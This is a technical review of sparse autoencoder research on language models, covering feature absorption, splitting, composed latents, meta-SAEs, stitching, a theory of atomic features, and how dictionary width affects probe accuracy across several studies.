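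One example of low recall comes from a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One of its latents detects tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

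To check that the model uses this contribution, the team ablated latents one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the wrong ones. Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other. After they removed the probe's direction from this latent, ablating it had no significant effect. So on this token, the model gets information about the first letter through a latent that appears to represent only the word "short".

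They turned this case into a measurement that could run on hundreds of SAEs:

1. Find the main latents for a letter with a k-sparse probe, adding a latent whenever it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens on which all the main latents are silent but the linear probe gets the letter right.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens, and count a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
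4. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens the linear probe classifies correctly as having that letter.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. Absorption also appeared in SAEs the team trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs, so it isn't limited to Google's SAEs or to those trained with an L1 penalty.

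The finding about sparsity is better supported than the one about width, because Gemma Scope has SAEs at several values of L0 for each layer. The finding about width comes from comparing only two sizes, and Google trained the 65,000-latent SAEs on twice as many tokens as the smaller ones, but it agrees with the derivation. Karvonen and colleagues have since measured absorption at more widths in SAEBench.

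The absorption rate probably understates how often absorption occurs. It counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. It also covers Gemma 2 2B only up to layer 17, because by about layer 18 attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, and ablating latents at the original word then has little effect.

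First letters may be an unusually bad case for absorption. Every common word is a special case of its first letter, and a dictionary that reconstructs text well will have latents for many common words. A concept with fewer frequent special cases offers fewer opportunities for absorption. Much of what researchers know about absorption rates comes from this one kind of concept, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to measure both splitting and absorption.

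### Latents for combinations

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but a latent can also represent a combination of unrelated concepts, which researchers call composition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates composition with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. With nine, it can instead have one for each colour-shape pair, and a blue square activates only one.

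The pair latent lowers the L1 penalty, just as the French cooking latent did in the earlier toy example, but covering every combination takes more latents than covering every single concept. Adding three sizes to this example brings the single concepts to 9 and the combinations to 27. Only a wide dictionary has room for many combinations, and it may end up with no latent for "blue" at all.

Latents for combinations of concepts can also take the place of latents for rarer concepts. Till considers a dictionary of three latents for three concepts, two of which are common and often occur together. The loss may be lowest when one latent represents each common concept alone and the third represents the pair, which leaves no latent for the rare concept. A fourth latent would solve this if the common concepts always appeared together in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the fourth latent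 may instead represent another mixture of the two common concepts.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs learn such pairs. Each of their inputs contained one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes". They trained a small network to compress each input into two numbers, then trained SAEs on the compressed inputs. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs, across a hundredfold range of learning rates and penalty strengths. When three-quarters of the inputs contained only one concept, more of the SAEs learned the single concepts, but not reliably.

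Readers of the post objected that the SAEs had described their data correctly. The small network stored the two colours as opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes as opposite ends of another. In the inputs with perfectly matched strengths, every activation therefore fell on a diagonal between the axes, and nothing in the data identified the axes, rather than the diagonals, as the true directions. The example is also unusual because it has four pairs and four single concepts, so representing the pairs needs no extra width. Anders and colleagues themselves expected SAEs to return to single concepts in larger sets, where each pair would be rare.

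I would be wrong to carry this result straight over to language models, whose concepts are far more numerous and unevenly distributed.

 

### Taking wide latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composition in a real language model. If the latent for a specific concept is a combination of general ones, its decoder direction should be roughly the sum of a few of their directions. They tested this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, so each training example was one latent's direction instead of one token's activation.

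The first SAE had 49,152 latents and came from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each of the first SAE's decoder directions, explaining 55% of their variance. For comparison, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, although a trained dictionary would do somewhat better, even on noise.

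Many of the parts make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby includes sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The one for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Absorption would produce first-letter parts like these, because a latent for one word has to supply the letter's direction when the general letter latent doesn't fire.

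To check the decompositions more systematically, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's own description from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Much of the wide dictionary can therefore be written as combinations of entries from a much narrower one.

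That supports Till's explanation of splitting but doesn't prove it. The meta-SAE leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be specific to Einstein or rugby. Bricken and colleagues would also expect shared parts, because on their account related true features point in similar directions. The model can use a direction as a unit even if that direction is close to a sum of general ones. Deciding between the two accounts would take evidence about what later layers do with these directions, and the meta-SAE decomposes only the directions themselves.

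### When a split does harm

Some splits cause a user little trouble. In one 16,000-latent SAE at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. Going from one latent to two raised the F1 of a k-sparse probe by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. A user can find both latents, see that little is missing, and combine them, or keep them separate, which is better for some purposes.

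*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) puts this kind of split in terms of sets. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs on which the broad latent activates and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ are the sets for the narrower ones, then

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_i \cap \theta_j \approx \emptyset \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

Together, the new latents cover the old latent's inputs with little overlap, because the sparsity penalty discourages several latents from being active on the same input. The three base64 latents fit this description well.

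Absorption also divides a concept among latents, in a sense. Every word starting with S still activates either the general S latent or the latent for that word, so the concept remains covered, but the word latents are hard to find. The inputs that most strongly activate the "short" latent are all forms of "short", so a person reading them has no reason to connect it with the letter S. A k-sparse probe doesn't help much, because each added latent covers only about one more word, and the score rises gradually with no clear point at which to stop adding them.

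The general latent seems to work because its strongest examples all start with S. Its gaps show up only when someone tests it on labelled words that should activate it. The gaps are also hard to predict from the concept alone, because they depend on which special cases have their own latents in that particular SAE. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses such as monitoring a model for deception, where a detector that fails on a few unknown cases could give false confidence.

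The same gaps affect interventions. Setting the "starts with S" latent to zero does nothing on "short", because that latent is already zero there. Chanin and colleagues edited the letter latents to try to make Gemma name a different first letter, and the edits worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the 65,000-latent ones.

Some splits may not correspond to anything in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial dataset on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, even though the data has no finer structure. For the splitting reported in GPT-2 small, the review found no study establishing that the split latents have distinct causal roles. The finer latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found do promote different words, but that evidence comes from a one-layer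 model.

Narrowing the dictionary can cause another problem, which the review calls hedging. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts can lower its error by merging concepts that tend to occur together into one latent. Chanin and colleagues concluded that tuning width and sparsity can reduce absorption but not eliminate it. Much wider dictionaries might do better than either theory of splitting implies. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports cases in which a general latent fades as the dictionary grows and then returns at larger widths.

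## Which new concepts a wider dictionary finds

Some latents in a wide dictionary have no counterpart in a narrow one. Anthropic's dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet both contain a group of latents for earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues checked the nearest directions in the 1-million-latent dictionary and found nothing related. Near the earthquake group, a single latent for San Francisco split into two at 4 million latents and eleven at 34 million. The extra latents therefore covered new concepts and also divided existing ones more finely. The proportion of each matters because a concept with no latent calls for a wider dictionary, but a narrower one may be needed if the concept's latent has split.

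### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues chose families of concepts whose members are easy to list. For each member, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and picked the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what activates each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A reference to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one with "especially" Feynman barely passed.

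Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept gets a latent depends on how often it appears in the training text. For example, chemical elements that appear often almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or never had none.

Templeton and colleagues then measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with one unambiguous name and counted how often the name appears as a separate word. The count is rough, since "lead", for example, is also a verb. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had a latent rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that weren't dead.

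| Latents trained | Working latents | One divided by working latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Training 32 times as many latents reached concepts only about 11 times rarer, because so many latents died. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion working latents. If an SAE must see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents.

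A latent can pass this test even if it represents only part of a concept or misses many of the concept's cases, as happens in absorption. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent activates on text that fits its explanation. They also couldn't tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in Sonnet's, because the two data mixtures were so similar.

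The frequency rule also doesn't determine how many of the added latents represent new concepts. Suppose a dictionary cut text into $N$ equally common pieces and gave each piece a latent. A concept more common than one in $N$ would fill at least one piece, and a rarer concept would share a piece with other concepts. The threshold would again be about $1/N$, even though most latents would represent fragments of common concepts.

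The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues leads to the same ambiguity. In this model, $\alpha$ is how quickly concepts get rarer, and $\beta$ is how quickly extra latents lower the loss on one concept. The frequency at which a concept first gets a latent is proportional to $N^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}$. A threshold near $1/N$ implies that the smaller rate is close to zero, but not whether that rate is $\alpha$ or $\beta$, which determines whether coverage grows in proportion to width.

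### Moving latents between dictionaries

A more direct test is to add a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one and see whether the reconstruction improves. Bussmann and Leask did this in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, using eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. All eight were trained with the same L1 penalty on 300 million tokens, so differences in data can't explain the results.

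Let $r = x-\hat{x}$ be the narrow SAE's error on some input. If the added latent has activation $g$ and a direction $d$ of length 1, the new squared error is

$$\lVert r - g\,d\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2g\,(r\cdot d) + g^2$$

This is lower than before only if $r\cdot d > g/2$, that is, only if the narrow SAE was missing more than half of what the new latent supplies.

The earlier example of the French recipe, with activation $(3,4)$, shows both outcomes. A dictionary with only a cooking latent outputs $(0,4)$, and adding a French latent active at 3 removes the whole error. A dictionary with both latents already outputs $(3,4)$. Adding a combined French cooking latent, active at 5, doubles that output and raises the squared error from 0 to 25. The combined latent could instead replace the other two, which would leave the output unchanged and cut the number of active latents from two to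 one.

Bussmann and Leask call a latent "novel" if it supplies something the narrow SAE lacks, and a "reconstruction" latent if it repeats or refines something already there. As a cheap way to sort them, they took each wide latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow SAE and drew the line at 0.7, roughly where the effect on error changes sign. They describe the exact value as somewhat arbitrary. For the 1,536 latents of the second-narrowest SAE, added one at a time to the narrowest, the line worked fairly well:

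| Highest similarity to the 768-latent SAE | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents activates on "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrow SAE activate on words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and their similarity to it is only 0.30 to 0.35. Where this latent is active, the narrow SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE at once lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% gap between the two SAEs.

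By this measure 43% of the wider SAE's latents were novel. Bussmann and Leask put the general split at about 35% novel and 65% reconstruction. How the share changes with width can be worked out from a merged dictionary they built. They began with the 768-latent SAE and went through the wider ones in order, adding each latent whose similarity to everything collected so far was below 0.7. The sizes of the merged dictionary at different stages imply these shares:

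| Width of the SAEs added | Latents in them | Novel latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | about 29,700 | 40% |

In GPT-2 small, the share of new directions barely fell with each doubling of width. The full merged dictionary, with about 40,000 latents, reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison isn't fair, though, because merging also raises L0, which had already reached 110 at 10,485 latents, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width.

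However, a latent can have a new direction without representing a new concept. A latent that mixes $n$ perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. An even mixture of three familiar concepts would count as novel, and the meta-SAE results suggest that many wide latents are such mixtures. The error test should detect them, because adding a mixture to the narrow SAE increases the error if the SAE already reconstructs the mixture's components. Nearly all of the 657 latents passed that test, but they came from the two narrowest dictionaries, where missing concepts should be easiest to find.

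Bussmann and Leask got similar results from two SAEs on Pythia-410M, another small language model. Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents. In that experiment, the effect on error changed sign at a similarity of about 0.4, so the 0.7 threshold and any share computed with it are specific to GPT-2. They also compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width and found matches for 94% of latents, so random variation between training runs accounts for little of the novelty in that model. In *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues warn that researchers may be using SAEs that lack concepts crucial to their task.

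### The theory of atomic features

If wider dictionaries keep adding directions, the old ones might survive or might dissolve into finer ones. Peng and colleagues have a theory in which the common ones survive. They assume that a model builds its representation $f(x)$ of a text from a fixed set of $M$ "atoms":

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is an atom's direction and $z_i(x)$ is its strength, which is zero or positive. At most $K$ atoms are active on any text, though $M$ can far exceed the number of dimensions. The atoms must be distinct enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them comes close to cancelling out. Otherwise, two different sets of atoms could produce the same representation, and nobody could tell which set was active.

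They prove from these assumptions that the atoms are the only efficient dictionary, provided every combination of atoms appears in the texts. A smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must use at least $2K$ entries for some texts. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is useful for that scene, but describing a tree standing alone then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

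Real SAEs have too few latents for all the atoms, and they reconstruct only approximately. The main result, the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. Let $T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j$ be the total for all atoms after the first $m$. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents then recovers every atom for which

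$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. A dictionary made of the $m$ most common atoms would have an error of at most the order of $T(m)$, so a well-trained one can't be much worse. Failing to represent atom $i$ costs an error of the order of $p_i$. If $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$, the dictionary can't have left that atom out.

As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the list of recovered atoms grows, but the guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls as $i^{-2}$, then $T(m)$ falls as $1/m$ and the guaranteed list grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so doubling it takes four times as many latents. If prevalence falls only as $1/i$, known as Zipf's law, the theorem guarantees almost no atoms until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of atoms. This case may be more realistic, since Templeton and colleagues suggest Zipf's law as a possible reason for their frequency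 threshold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The recovery principle also requires that the SAE use the right number of active latents, $K$, and that each atom in every pair sometimes occur without the other. Hierarchies break the second condition, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". A further theorem shows that when a parent concept always occurs with exactly one of its two children, a wide enough dictionary has one latent that activates with the parent and one for each child.

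The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a narrow SAE have a match in every wider SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share latents for the concepts that are common in both.
3. A wide enough SAE has latents for a general concept and for its special cases, even if the general one went missing at some intermediate width.

### What happened in two embedding models

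Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They set $k$ to 32 at the four narrowest widths, 64 at the next three, and 128 at the two widest.

For the first prediction, a latent counted as persistent if every wider SAE had a latent whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Second copies of some Gemini SAEs were also trained from a different random start.

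| Width | Gemini: match in a second copy | Gemini: match in every wider SAE | Nemotron: match in every wider SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The second copies show how many directions are lost when an SAE is retrained at the same width. At 32,768 latents, widening the Gemini SAE lost only slightly more directions than retraining it did, so most of the loss may be random variation. At 512 latents, the random start mattered little, and widening replaced about a third of the directions that retraining would have kept. Widening therefore does change the narrowest dictionaries, even though most of their directions survive.

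More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the persistent latent was more common than the non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of pairs.

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with k-means, which sorts texts into a fixed number of clusters and puts each text in exactly one. K-means is close to the dictionary imagined earlier that only cuts text into pieces. As the number of clusters grew, all the clusters got smaller. Wider SAEs instead kept a similar number of broad latents and added more narrow ones. This is evidence that SAEs do more than subdivide, although part of the difference arises because an SAE can describe one text with both broad and narrow latents and k-means can't.

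The test of the second prediction used SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on different collections of text, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched across any two collections. With principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data varies most, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%, so similar data alone evidently doesn't produce the overlap. But common concepts would probably also recur in a sparse dictionary of a model that had no exact atoms, so neither of the first two results supports the atomic theory in particular.

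Only the third prediction conflicts with the usual account of splitting. Peng and colleagues used three labelled hierarchies, of word beginnings, places and species. For each category, they chose the best single latent on half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. In the species hierarchy, those levels run from kingdom to genus.

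Words beginning with "a" show a general latent breaking up and coming back. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which Gemini's best "a" latent activates:

| Width | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of the "a" words in place of the general "a" latent. The direction of the "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 times the widest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such a mixture a molecule, and the same arrangement occurs in absorption. In the widest SAE the mixtures had separated, and the "ab", "ap" and "as" latents activated alongside the general one, each on 75% to 80% of its own words.

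A search of the widest Gemini SAE found 114,762 pairs of latents in which the more general one was active on at least 70% of the specific one's texts. Some of these pairs form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The pairs show that general and specific latents can coexist on a large scale, but they can't show how often absorption happens, because the search excluded pairs below the 70% threshold.

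### Whether this contradicts splitting and absorption

The SAEs in the last table differed in $k$ as well as width. Those with 512 and 2,048 latents had $k=32$, and the one with 131,072 had $k=128$. When Peng and colleagues also gave the narrower SAEs $k=128$, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This weakens the example as evidence that width alone brings a lost concept back.

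The proofs on the two sides are compatible because they concern different objectives. In the derivation by Chanin and colleagues, absorption helps because it reduces the number of active latents or the L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues assume the code has room for every atom present, so absorption doesn't have this benefit. They also assume that the strengths of a general concept and its special case vary freely, so absorption causes reconstruction errors. Suppose "starts with S" has strength 1 on some token and "short" has strength 2. An absorbing latent that adds both directions equally would be active at 2, and would supply the S direction at strength 2 instead of 1. The general latent can't correct this because its activation can't be negative.

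A badly absorbed latent could still count as perfectly persistent, because when a specific latent absorbs part of a general one, the general latent's decoder direction can stay exactly the same while the inputs that activate it change. In a second version of the test, Peng and colleagues correlated activations, and 59.7% of Gemini's latents and 66.4% of Nemotron's persisted at width 4,096. Even this version can miss substantial absorption. If two rare on-off latents are identical except that one misses half of the other's cases, their correlation is still about $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$, just above the cutoff. The F1 scores and the "a" example are better evidence because they count missed cases directly.

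Chanin and colleagues found more absorption with 65,000 latents than with 16,000 in Gemma 2 2B at a similar L0, but Peng and colleagues found no dip for the "a" latent in Gemini's embeddings at a fixed $k$ of 128. These results could both be right, because Peng and colleagues embedded each word on its own, and 128 active latents may be enough for a single word but too few for a token that carries the context of a whole passage. They suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

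Peng and colleagues argue that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong, because the latents around the Golden Gate Bridge point in similar directions, as mixtures with a shared part would. In their own Gemini SAEs, the median similarity between latents for "a" words fell from 0.144 at about 33,000 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, where $k$ was also twice as large. If they are right about Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, allowing more active latents at the same width should turn some of the eleven San Francisco latents back into one general latent plus latents for the details.

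### From coverage to use

Finding a latent for a concept is only a first step towards using it. The F1 tests on the embedding models come closest to a practical task, since they use one latent as a detector on unseen examples. For places, success depended on the input as well as the width. No width detected continents reliably until Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in". They didn't compare the latents with an ordinary linear probe on the same embeddings. Embedding models don't generate text, so these results also can't show whether persistent latents are better for steering. Bussmann and Leask judged latents by reconstruction and didn't test them on tasks.

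A concept without its own latent may still be detectable from a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A probe that combines several latents may be able to detect the London boroughs without their own latents in the same way.

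## Whether wider dictionaries give better probes

How much feature splitting hurts a probe depends on how many latents the probe may use. Suppose half the texts in a test are French and $m$ latents divide the French texts equally among them. Each French text activates exactly one of these latents, and no other text activates any. A probe on $k$ of them gets every non-French text right and catches a fraction $k/m$ of the French ones. As long as $k$ is no larger than $m$, its accuracy is

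$$0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{k}{m}$$

| Latents in the probe | Concept in 1 latent | In 2 latents | In 5 latents | In 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The score of a probe on one latent drops from 1.0 to 0.75 when the concept splits in two, and to 0.6 when it splits in five. The score of a probe on 16 latents does not drop in either case.

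Absorption also lowers the accuracy of small probes, and recovering that accuracy can take many more latents. In the earlier example of 1,000 words starting with S, latents for the hundred most common words absorbed the feature, so the general latent was active on only 31% of occurrences. If half the tokens in a test start with S, a probe using only the general latent scores 0.65. Adding the latents for the 15 most common words raises the score to about 0.88, and reaching 1.0 requires all hundred.

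Widening can also help, because a concept that had no latent may gain one. Suppose we probe for 100 concepts, and a wider dictionary gains a perfect latent for 10 that were undetectable before but splits the latent for each of 20 others in two. With one latent per probe, the new latents raise the average score by 5 points and the splits lower it by 5. A flat average across widths can therefore hide large changes for particular concepts.

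### The best single latent in GPT-2 small

The most favourable result for wide dictionaries comes from Gao and colleagues, who put together 61 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment and language identification. They trained TopK SAEs of different widths on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For each task, they recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss that any one-latent probe achieved:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log p_i-(1-y)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

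Here $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the probability that it is present according to a probe on latent $i$ with weight $w$ and bias $b$. The loss is 0 for a probe that is always certain and right, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for one that always gives a probability of 0.5. In the French example, the best single latent has a loss of 0 before splitting, about 0.48 after splitting in two and 0.62 after splitting in five, so splitting would show up in this measure.

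The average loss over the 61 tasks generally fell as the dictionary got wider. The loss was worse in SAEs with 512 active latents, but those codes are hardly sparse, since GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 numbers. On these tasks, the additions to the dictionary seem to have helped the best single latent more than splitting hurt it.

Choosing the latent by loss probably helps wide dictionaries. The usual k-sparse probe chooses by difference in average activation, which can favor a strong latent over a reliable one. Suppose one latent activates at 10 on a fifth of the French texts and another activates at 1 on all of them. Their average activations on French are 2 and 1, so the usual probe uses the first, which scores only 0.6. Choosing by loss selects the second, which scores 1.0. Wide dictionaries have more narrow latents that could be chosen wrongly this way, and some of them are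 strong. For example, the "short" latent that absorbed "starts with S" was about five times as active as the general one.

Gao and colleagues also fitted their probes to the latents' values before TopK had set any to zero. In the toy dictionary from the start of this report, the encoder gives the French latent a value of 3 on a French recipe. TopK with one active latent then sets that value to 0, because the French cooking latent has a value of 5. A probe on the final code misses the French, but a probe on the earlier value can still use the 3. Probing before TopK removes gaps caused by competition between latents. It doesn't remove absorption, which changes the encoder itself and makes the general latent's value 0 even before TopK.

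Luck also raises the score of the best latent, and it does so slightly more in wider dictionaries. If the same 1,000 examples are used to choose and score the best latent, the best of 16,384 useless latents will reach 56% to 57% accuracy by chance, and the best of 524,288 will reach 57% to 58%. The difference is small and matters only for concepts with no good latent, but many of the measured effects of width are also around one point. Scoring the chosen latent on fresh examples removes the problem.

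Gao and colleagues called their probe metric "quite noisy", and Karvonen and colleagues gave the same warning about theirs. The choice of tasks also rests on strong assumptions about which concepts a model naturally represents. A dictionary can score badly because the model doesn't naturally represent the category the experimenter chose.

Leask and colleagues tested the same layer of the same model and found no general trend in probe accuracy with width. Their eight SAEs, also used in the stitching experiments, share their training data and have L0 values between 35 and 44, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons of width alone. They built probes on the top latent and on the top 50 for eight benchmark datasets, on subjects such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text. They describe the relationship between SAE size and accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent".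 With only eight datasets, a few concepts gaining or losing a good latent could easily change the average. They recommend trying several widths on the task at hand.

### 113 tasks on Gemma 2 9B

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no datasets and deliberately including some they expected to be hard. The questions include whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a place is in Manhattan. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

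The researchers used the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where ordinary probes worked best. For each text, they took the activation at the last token and passed it through the SAE. They then trained k-sparse probes on up to 1,024 examples, using regression with an L1 penalty. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

They scored each probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the French example, the AUC comes out the same as the accuracy. A French text that activates one of the probe's latents ranks above every other text, and the remaining French texts tie with the non-French ones, which gives

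$$\frac{k}{m}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)=0.5+0.5\,\frac{k}{m}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues found that width had almost no effect on probe performance. Narrower SAEs did slightly better on average across all datasets, values of $k$ and values of L0. L0 and $k$ mattered more, and probes improved as either increased. For the rest of their study, they kept only three widths, of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, and used the SAE with the highest L0 at each.

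However, averaging over $k$ makes harm from splitting hard to see. In the breakdown by dataset, $k$ runs through the powers of two from 1 to 512. In the French example, a split in two lowers the score at $k=1$ from 1.0 to 0.75, but the average over those ten values only from 1.0 to 0.975. A slope close to zero is therefore good evidence that width matters little to someone using dozens of latents, but weaker evidence that it matters little to someone who wants a single latent to monitor.

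The averages over L0 aren't perfectly matched across widths either. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's autoencoders of different widths with matching penalty strengths, which don't guarantee matching L0. Since L0 affects the score more than width does, even a modest mismatch could change such a shallow slope.

For nearly all the datasets, the score rose steadily as the probe gained latents. Most curves were fairly smooth, though some jumped at a particular $k$. Adding a single good latent to the probe would cause such a jump. A smooth rise fits a concept that is spread over many latents, or one that the SAE captures only through loosely related latents.

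The choice between an SAE probe and an ordinary one mattered more than the SAE's width. For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues tried five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and kept whichever did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, they selected an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. They found a similar lack of benefit on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with about 128,000 latents.

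### Early and late layers

Karvonen and colleagues found that the effect of width depended on the layer. They compared dictionaries at several layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Wider dictionaries were strictly worse for sparse probing in early layers, but the results were mixed in later ones, up to layer 19. They suggest that this may be because later layers tend to represent more abstract concepts.

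That explanation fits the worked example. In an early layer, much of the activation still represents individual words, so an SAE may represent medical writing mainly through latents for "patient", "dose" and other common medical terms. A wider SAE adds latents for less common words and phrases, so a probe limited to a few latents covers a smaller share of the texts. In a later layer, the model may have a direction for medical writing itself, which can keep its own latent as the SAE widens. Nobody has yet shown that this is why the layers differ.

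Width made little difference to probe scores at layer 12. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same amount of data, and the SAEs' probe scores fell in a narrow range across widths, sparsities and types of SAE. All the SAEs clearly beat probes on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65, so their latents were useful detectors at every width.

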